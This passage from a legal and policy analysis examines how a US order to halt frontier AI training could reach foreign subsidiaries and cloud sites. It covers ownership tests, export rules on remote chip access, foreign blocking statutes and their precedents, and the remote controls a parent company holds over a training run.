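An ownership test adds more for cloud providers. A customer can rent chips through a website without anyone in the United States approving the deal, and foreign companies may hold the contract and own the machines. The government could argue that the American parent is supplying the service because its engineers maintain the software. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary AWS region but weaker for the European Sovereign Cloud, whose staff can run the software without the parent's help. There, the subsidiary clause is the only part of the order that clearly applies to the company with the chips.

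So a president who mainly wanted to stop American developers could do without the ownership clause, at least at first, but would need it to also stop Europeans from training on American-owned machines.

### Selling out of the test

An American company can take a foreign subsidiary outside the Iran rule by giving up majority ownership and control. Suppose an American provider's Finnish subsidiary is worth $2 billion. The provider sells 51% to a Finnish pension fund for $1.02 billion. The test counts either votes or value, so the provider keeps only 49% of each. It also has to give up its board majority, for example by keeping three of seven seats.

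The part of the test that covers control of a company's "actions, policies, or personnel decisions" is harder to escape. The provider might want to keep the right to choose the chief executive, a veto over the budget, or a contract to manage the data center. Any of these could bring the subsidiary back within the test, which sets no numerical threshold for this kind of control. A cautious provider would end up in a position like Google's in S3NS, where Google licenses software and collects a share of the profits.

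Such a sale usually takes months, so a company could not use it to rescue a run the government had already ordered it to stop. It could restructure in advance if it expected an order. The government could respond by applying the test to ownership on a date before the order, or by requiring a license to sell a covered company. It could also use a wider test, like the one in the Treasury's proposed investment rules, which includes the power to direct a company by contract.

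A company can also fall outside the test without selling anything, if no single American holds enough of it. Nebius is a Dutch company listed in New York. Even if thousands of American investors together owned most of such a company, none of them would own half, so the Iran rule's test would probably not apply. An AI developer with dispersed shareholders might be tempted to move its legal home abroad for the same reason, although its American offices and staff would remain US persons.

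G42, by contrast, is under pressure to move toward American ownership. Its permission to buy advanced chips without a license runs out in April 2027. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new American vehicle. A majority sale to one American company would bring G42 under the ownership test. A vehicle organized under US law would be a US person from the start, so even the ordinary ban would apply to it. Chip export rules have made American ownership valuable, and a training ban would reduce that value.

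### Chip rules that follow the customer

Those export rules, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can also reach sites that an ownership test would not, because they apply to a controlled chip no matter who owns it. A new BIS rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries because they can't lawfully buy them.

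BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

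Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. At 16 bits, 12 million units is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about five months at full speed to reach 10^25 operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer. BIS also adds together linked data centers that share work, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting one customer across several buildings.

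The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a Malaysian data center begins serving a large Chinese customer two years after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license for that change of use, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports. That threat can work even against a company with no American owners or US assets, because the company will want newer chips.

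The BIS rule comes close to the method a training halt would need. A similar rule for training runs above 10^25 operations would cover G42 and Nebius as well as AWS. Because BIS regulates the chips rather than customers' remote access to them, the rule partly avoids the question of whether remote access is an export. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a House-passed bill to extend export controls to remote access had not become law when the rule came out.

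There are limits to how far BIS could extend this. The November rule depends on the customer's ties to an embargoed country, and a rule against French or American customers would need a different security justification. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals as contestable. BIS has also been cautious about chips already in use, and its May 31 guidance (BIS 2026) did not require bona fide data center operators to stop their existing activities. A site that used only Chinese-made chips might fall outside such a rule.

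American ownership helps a company elsewhere in the November rule. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. A company with an American parent is exempt if the exporter files certain reports, so an American provider's subsidiary in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian rival. BIS could in principle add a condition to the exemption, such as no unlicensed training above a certain size, which would let it control American subsidiaries through the chips they want to buy.

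### The exemption for the UAE

BIS had loosened its rules for the UAE four months earlier. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, moved the country into the group that gets the best treatment under US export law. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of the group that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes.

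The change is narrower than many headlines suggested. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, points out that it gives easier access to recipients that BIS has approved by name and leaves the underlying controls in place. Three kinds of recipient can now get advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027, unless they have become American companies by then; and
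- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Any other company can ask BIS to add it to the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

By doing this, the government has given up some of its control over training, because each license let it ask what the buyer planned to do with the chips and attach conditions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that G42 was getting chips despite reports that sensitive technology might reach China.

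But approval under the July rule does not override BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users. Under the November rule on Chinese customers, for example, G42 still needs a license to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A rule on training runs could go in the same part of the regulations and would then apply to all the approved recipients, including the Emirati government.

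The US government may also be able to see how G42's clusters are used. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check its clusters for breaches of US export rules. If the system can show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, it could probably also reveal a large training run. BIS could make that kind of reporting, or a limit on training, a condition of renewing G42's access in April 2027.

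## Would host countries let the subsidiary obey?

Most subsidiaries have obeyed US orders, even where the host government protested. When a host government or court did step in, it generally prevailed within days or weeks. Host governments and courts could also resist an order to halt AI training, but an American parent company can often shut down a training run from California, a form of remote control that earlier parent companies mostly lacked.

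### Trailers for China, 1965

In late 1964 Berliet, a French truck maker, ordered trailers and other truck equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but shareholders linked to Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of it, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. The United States had an embargo on China under TWEA, and in January 1965 the Treasury ordered the Detroit company to stop the sale. The company told its French subsidiary to suspend the contract.

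Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to claim heavy damages. The subsidiary's French directors, who held three of the eight board seats, sued their American colleagues. On February 16 a commercial court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment on May 22. The judges thought that breaking the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the American directors had favored their shareholder's interests over the company's. They said little about American foreign policy.

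The Treasury took no further action, reasoning that Americans did not control Fruehauf-France while the administrator ran it. This let Washington drop the matter without conceding that its order had been wrong. A host-country court can therefore take a company outside an ownership test, at least temporarily, without anyone selling a share.

### Compressors for the Soviet Union, 1982

After Poland's Communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting turbine rotors that West European manufacturers needed for a gas pipeline from Siberia, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment to American designs. He based the extension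 on the export control statute, not IEEPA.

France, Britain, West Germany and Italy all said they would defy the US pipeline sanctions. Dresser France, which belonged to Dresser Industries of Dallas, almost entirely through a Liechtenstein company, had agreed to make 21 compressors for the pipeline. Its American parent told it to stop, but on August 23 the French government ordered it to deliver. Critics in France said President Mitterrand's decision might be illegal and would harm relations with Washington (The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982)).

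Dresser and Dresser France sued the Commerce Department the same day to prevent sanctions, according to a court order on Leagle. But on August 26 the first three compressors left on a Soviet ship, and the department barred Dresser France from buying any American goods or technology. It imposed the same ban on Creusot-Loire, a French company with no American owner that had helped with the shipment.

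Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid four companies to comply with the American controls. One of them, John Brown, shipped six turbines, and Washington penalized it too. Some American officials worried that a full export ban would destroy the firm. The department limited the penalty to oil and gas technology and later narrowed the French penalties as well.

President Reagan lifted the controls on November 13, 1982, less than five months after extending them, and announced an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that French officials denied France had joined the agreement. The allies had won on the main point, since their companies could fill the orders.

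But the American measures did cause damage, mostly by withholding things the Europeans needed. John Brown could not finish its remaining turbines on time without General Electric's rotors. Dresser also reportedly cut its French subsidiary off from a computer in Pittsburgh that held the technical data the subsidiary used to prepare bids, an early example of a parent remotely disabling part of its subsidiary.

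Withholding a part works only if nobody else can supply it. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged that the most likely way around the shortage was for the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which already had a contract with the Soviets, to make 40 rotors to General Electric's design.

### Cuban pajamas in Canada, 1997

In March 1997 shoppers at a Wal-Mart in Winnipeg noticed pajamas with "Made in Cuba" labels. American officials told Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary to stop selling them, and it took them off the shelves. Canadian officials then warned that the subsidiary could be fined up to C$1.5 million for obeying. It put the pajamas back on sale within two weeks.

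Clark, in *Dealing with U.S. Extraterritorial Sanctions and Foreign Countermeasures*, infers that Wal-Mart thought the Canadian risk more severe. A US spokesman said officials were considering whether to act against the company. The case embarrassed everyone involved and the goods were worth very little, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. It does show that a subsidiary may change its decision when the host government makes a believable threat.

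### What Canada's law forbids

The Canadian threat was based on a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. International law ordinarily treats a company as a national of the country where it was organized, so host governments regard American orders to local companies as interference and pass blocking statutes in response.

Canada's *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act* (1985) lets the attorney general, with the foreign minister's agreement, issue orders against foreign measures that harm significant Canadian trade interests or infringe Canadian sovereignty. An order can require anyone in Canada to report such a measure, and can forbid them to obey the measure or a parent company's "directives, instructions, intimations of policy or other communications" about it. The act does not itself ban compliance with any particular American sanctions program.

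An order by the Government of Canada (1992) used these powers against the Cuba embargo, just as Congress was ending licenses for subsidiaries. It replaced a similar order from 1990. A 1996 amendment extended the ban on complying with the embargo to directors, officers and senior employees. The ban applies even if compliance was only one of a company's reasons for turning down Cuban business.

A company convicted on the more serious type of charge faces a fine of up to C$1.5 million. An individual faces up to C$150,000 and five years in prison. The attorney general must consent to any prosecution, and the government must first have served the order on the accused. Companies and individuals cannot apply for an exemption, but the government has much the same flexibility because the attorney general can withhold consent.

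Canada doesn't appear to have prosecuted anyone under the statute. One reason is that the ban depends on motive. A Canadian subsidiary may refuse a Cuban order because the price is too low or the customer is unreliable, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the embargo was the real reason. Clark advises companies that avoid a sanctioned country to record their business reasons when they make the decision.

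### What the European statute forbids

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, mainly in response to new American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, or with orders based on those laws, whether directly or through a subsidiary. The original annex included the Cuba regulations. In August 2018, after President Trump withdrew the US from the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added several Iran measures, including the regulations that contain the Iran rule.

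The statute covers companies formed under the law of an EU country, so it binds the Delaware software company's Irish subsidiary but not the Delaware company's Dublin branch. It may therefore forbid the subsidiary to obey an American law that the branch is free to obey.

European companies must also tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests. European courts must not enforce American judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover their losses from whoever caused them. The main exception is that the Commission may authorize a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

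Each member state sets its own penalties. Germany's maximum is €500,000, which is small compared with what OFAC can impose on a large company. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by a Palestinian human rights group, describes implementation of the statute as limited and says member states have taken different approaches.

One of the few cases involving an American-owned company took place in Austria. In 2007 the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers because the American investment firm Cerberus was buying it. The Austrian government opened proceedings against the bank. BAWAG then obtained American permission to keep its Cuban customers and restored the accounts, and Austria dropped the case.

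### Bank Melli v. Telekom Deutschland

Private lawsuits have tested the European statute more than governments have. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank that the United States had just put back on its sanctions list. Telekom gave no reasons and had not asked the Commission for authorization. Its parent group made about half its revenue in the United States.

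Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's highest court how to read the statute. The case was the Court of Justice's first opportunity to rule on the statute's scope (Mayer Brown 2021).

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) held that a company breaks the EU blocking statute if it follows a listed American law, even if no American official has told it to. It also held that a customer can rely on the statute in an ordinary contract dispute. Under the judgment, a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American law, it must prove that it was not.

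The last point makes the statute much easier to enforce, since the company holds the evidence of its own motives. But the court also held that a national court may force a company to keep a contract only if the resulting losses would not be disproportionate, and that the national court should consider whether the company asked for authorization. This limit probably helps large multinationals most, because they can point to the greatest losses in America. A subsidiary whose parent faced its own penalties would have a stronger argument than Telekom, which had no American majority owner.

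### Why subsidiaries usually obey

In all four disputes, the subsidiary first did what the United States wanted. The instructions from Detroit and Dallas, the empty shelf in Winnipeg and the closed accounts in Vienna all came before any pressure from the host country. A subsidiary's managers owe their jobs to the parent, and the parent can lose far more in the United States than the subsidiary can lose at home.

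Most such decisions never reach a court. On August 8, 2018, one day after it became illegal for Italian companies to obey the Iran rule, Rice Lake told its Italian subsidiary to stop selling to Iran. No Italian authority appears to have objected when the subsidiary ended its direct sales.

American courts have given subsidiaries and their managers little protection from the conflict. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), the Purolite prosecution, the defendants argued that Canadian, British and European law had compelled them to sell to Cuba. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania rejected this because the blocking statutes only forbade refusing to trade with Cuba for a particular reason and did not require anyone to trade. The judge also saw no realistic possibility of prosecution abroad and noted that no foreign government had sent the defendants a specific order.

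The ruling suggests that a host government can best help a subsidiary by giving it a direct, written order that it cannot refuse. France gave Dresser France such an order, and Washington penalized the company anyway. But Washington acted through an administrative ban, and the courts never reached a final decision on the defense. Clark calls the defense uncertain because the Supreme Court has not adopted it for cases of this kind.

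OFAC can remove the conflict by granting a license, as it routinely did for Cuban trade under the 1975 policy. Clark notes that the government might license a transaction to avoid an international dispute, but that applying for a license can worsen a subsidiary's position under a blocking statute. Under a new IEEPA order on AI, OFAC could grant licenses unless Congress intervened, as it did over Cuba.

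### Would the statutes cover an order on AI training?

No existing blocking measure would automatically forbid a subsidiary from obeying an American order on AI training, but some governments could act faster than others.

| Law | Does it already cover such an order? | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1985 act | No. The Cuba order covers only trade with Cuba | The attorney general issues a new order, with the foreign minister's agreement |
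| EU, Regulation 2271/96 | No. It covers only the laws in its annex | The Commission adds the order to the annex, and the European Parliament and member states have time to object |
| United Kingdom, 1980 act | No | A minister names the American measure and directs companies not to comply |
| Mexico, 1996 law | Probably not. It covers foreign laws with certain aims, such as forcing political change by blocking trade | Probably a new law |

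Canada could move fastest. Its blocking statute lets the attorney general act against a measure that a foreign state "is proposing or is likely to take", so a Canadian order could be ready before the American one. Canada has also used the statute outside the Cuba dispute. In January 2015 the state of Alaska planned to rebuild a ferry terminal that it leased in Prince Rupert, British Columbia, under rules requiring American steel. The *Certain Foreign Extraterritorial Measures (United States) Order, 2014* (2015) forbade anyone in Canada to follow those rules on the project. The order took effect the day it was registered, before it was published. Alaska then canceled the project.

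Canadian lawyers might dispute whether a ban on training is a measure "affecting international trade or commerce", as the statute requires. A ban on renting chips to foreign customers clearly would qualify. It is less clear that a ban would qualify if it stopped a subsidiary from using its own staff to train its parent's model, though the resulting model would normally cross a border.

The EU is less predictable. It took about three months to add the Iran measures in 2018, but it has been much slower with American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crimes court in The Hague.

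In January 2025, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to add the expected US sanctions on the International Criminal Court to the annex of the EU blocking statute, according to the Union of European Federalists' *Statement on the EU Blocking Statute*. Spain and Slovenia made a similar request in 2026 (Eunews, 2026). On October 9 the United States sanctioned the court itself. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the Commission to act before the US license for winding down business with the court expired. The *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (Coalition for the International Criminal Court, 2026) warned that technology companies and banks serving the court were at risk.

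The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, still called the blocking statute a last resort in November (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026)). On December 4 Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, again gave no date for using it to protect the International Criminal Court from US sanctions, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*).

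The Iran measures threatened large European companies' contracts, and the EU may move faster when money is at stake. But even three months would be a long time for an AI developer, since the 16,000-chip run in Finland would pass the model order's threshold in less than five days.

### The first days of a halt

Suppose the president issues the model order while the Delaware company's Irish subsidiary is training a model in Finland on machines owned by an American cloud provider's Finnish subsidiary.

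OFAC would publish the order but probably not send it to the Irish company. The Delaware company's lawyers would read it and tell the Irish directors, and the cloud provider's lawyers would tell the Finnish company. American citizens on the Irish staff would have to stop work at once. Everyone else would have up to 72 hours to save the half-trained model and shut down the run.

The Irish directors owe their duties to the Irish company, not to the Delaware parent or the US government, but those duties would rarely stop them from obeying the US rules. A solvent company's interests are hard to separate from those of its sole shareholder, and the company could lose its funding and its access to the group's software if it went ahead with the training run. If the directors still refused to obey, the parent could replace them, within days if the company's constitution allows it.

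No one has an obvious reason to sue to keep this run going. Fruehauf-France had minority directors, a French customer and a factory full of workers. The Irish company has no minority shareholders and is training a model for its own group. The Finnish landlord and the electricity supplier would want to be paid, but neither needs the training to continue. A government would also find it awkward to explain why it was forcing an American group to develop a product the group wanted to drop.

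A French developer renting machines in Frankfurt from an American provider is much closer to Berliet. It has a contract, employees and investors, and its government may regard it as a national asset. German courts can issue interim injunctions within days in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. If the developer won one, the provider's German or Luxembourg company would have a specific order from a German court to keep the machines available and an American order to withdraw them.

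The most likely outcome is that OFAC would license the provider to finish the contract. The license could carry conditions, such as requiring the developer to accept a security inspection or stay below a certain size. If the United States refused a license, the provider would have to choose between contempt of court in Germany and penalties in America. Most providers would probably protect their American business and pay damages in Europe, as long as the German court did not take control of the data center.

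A ministry could act as fast as a court if it already had the legal power. France needed two months to decide what to do about Dresser, but the compressors left three days after it gave the order. But powers to requisition goods may not cover a computing service, so a government might have to pass an emergency law first.

Delay favors whoever can act first, normally the parent. If a court intervened after two weeks, the machines would already be idle and the staff reassigned. The court could order the companies to resume training, and they would have lost only time if someone had kept a saved copy of the model. If the parent held the only copy, the order might achieve very little.

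### What the parent can switch off

An American parent company could threaten the managers of its foreign factory, but it could not easily stop the machines from across the Atlantic. An AI training run, however, depends on many things that an American parent or supplier may control remotely.

| What the parent or supplier withdraws | How soon it takes effect | What could keep the run going |
|---|---|---|
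| Login credentials and cloud accounts | Minutes | Local administrators with their own access |
| The saved model and training data | Minutes, if the parent controls the storage or encryption keys | A separate local copy |
| Code and monitoring tools | Minutes for hosted tools, later for copied code | A local copy and engineers who understand it |
| American staff, and others who answer to headquarters | The same day | A capable local team |
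| Money for chips and power | When the next payment falls due | A local investor or the host government |
| Chip servicing and software updates | Weeks or months | Spare parts and independent technicians |

Credentials are the most effective of these. Engineers in California often administer the accounts that start, monitor and restart a run. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government letter, which shows how fast a company can act when it controls the system centrally, though that case involved customers' access, not training.

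The parent may not be able to interrupt the run by changing passwords in California if the Irish company administers its own accounts and holds the code, the data and a recent copy of the model. Companies sometimes create this independence deliberately, as with Europe's sovereign clouds. A regulator who wanted to be able to halt training abroad might therefore ask who owns the company and how many people outside the United States could run the system without the parent's help.

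Withholding chip servicing would be a poor way to stop a training run in an emergency. Large clusters fail often. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from hardware. At that rate, the Finnish run would suffer about 35 interruptions in four and a half days. But Meta's software recovered from nearly all of them with little human help, so a short run could probably finish on spare parts. Without servicing, a cluster would decline over months, which matters more for a host state that has seized the site than for a run already in progress.

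A parent acting from California would also avoid much of the force of a blocking statute. Canada's law can forbid a Canadian company to follow its parent's instructions, but if the parent disables its own accounts, the Canadian company has not followed any instruction. The EU statute has a similar gap. A customer could still try to recover its losses from the parent, and the EU statute allows courts to seize the responsible company's assets in Europe, including its shares in local subsidiaries.

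Once a local court has appointed an administrator, deleting files from the subsidiary's machines could break local computer-crime law, and the parent's employees in that country might face the charges.

### A host government with a stake

The conflict would be sharper if a state owned part of the project and wanted training to continue. G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia have close ties to their governments, which have made AI a national priority. Either government could resist a US order without a blocking statute, by using its votes on the board, declining to enforce any American claim, or issuing a decree.

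Suppose Humain owns 60% of a Saudi venture, and an American developer owns the rest and trains its models there. The order makes the developer stop training, so the developer changes the passwords, encrypts the saved model and recalls its engineers. The Saudi side still has the building, the power supply and the chips. Without the code and the staff, it probably couldn't finish the American model, but it could train its own model on the cluster or rent the cluster to a developer from another country.

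If the government seized the site before the American company had secured the model, it might also get a half-trained copy, which is the danger cited as the emergency in the model order. The order's 72-hour shutdown period would protect against this only if the host did not know a shutdown was coming, or if the company had encrypted the model from the start and kept the keys elsewhere. A developer that expected a halt would be wise to encrypt the model this way in any case.

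A recent Dutch case suggests how quickly a state can take control of a foreign-owned technology company. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. The next day an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, and on October 7 the court put almost all of the owner's shares under an administrator.

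The Dutch government gained legal control of Nexperia within a week, but it could not make the company's Chinese operations obey. Nexperia sent most of its chips to its own factory in China for packaging, and China restricted exports from there. The Chinese unit stopped taking instructions from the Dutch head office, and car makers in several countries began to run short of parts. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order.

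A Gulf state that seized an American cluster would face a similar problem, because it would still depend on the United States for new chips, spare parts and software. Washington could cut it off from American technology, as it did Dresser France, and this would harm a data center far more than it harmed a compressor maker. But the cutoff would take months to have an effect, and the seized chips would keep working until then.
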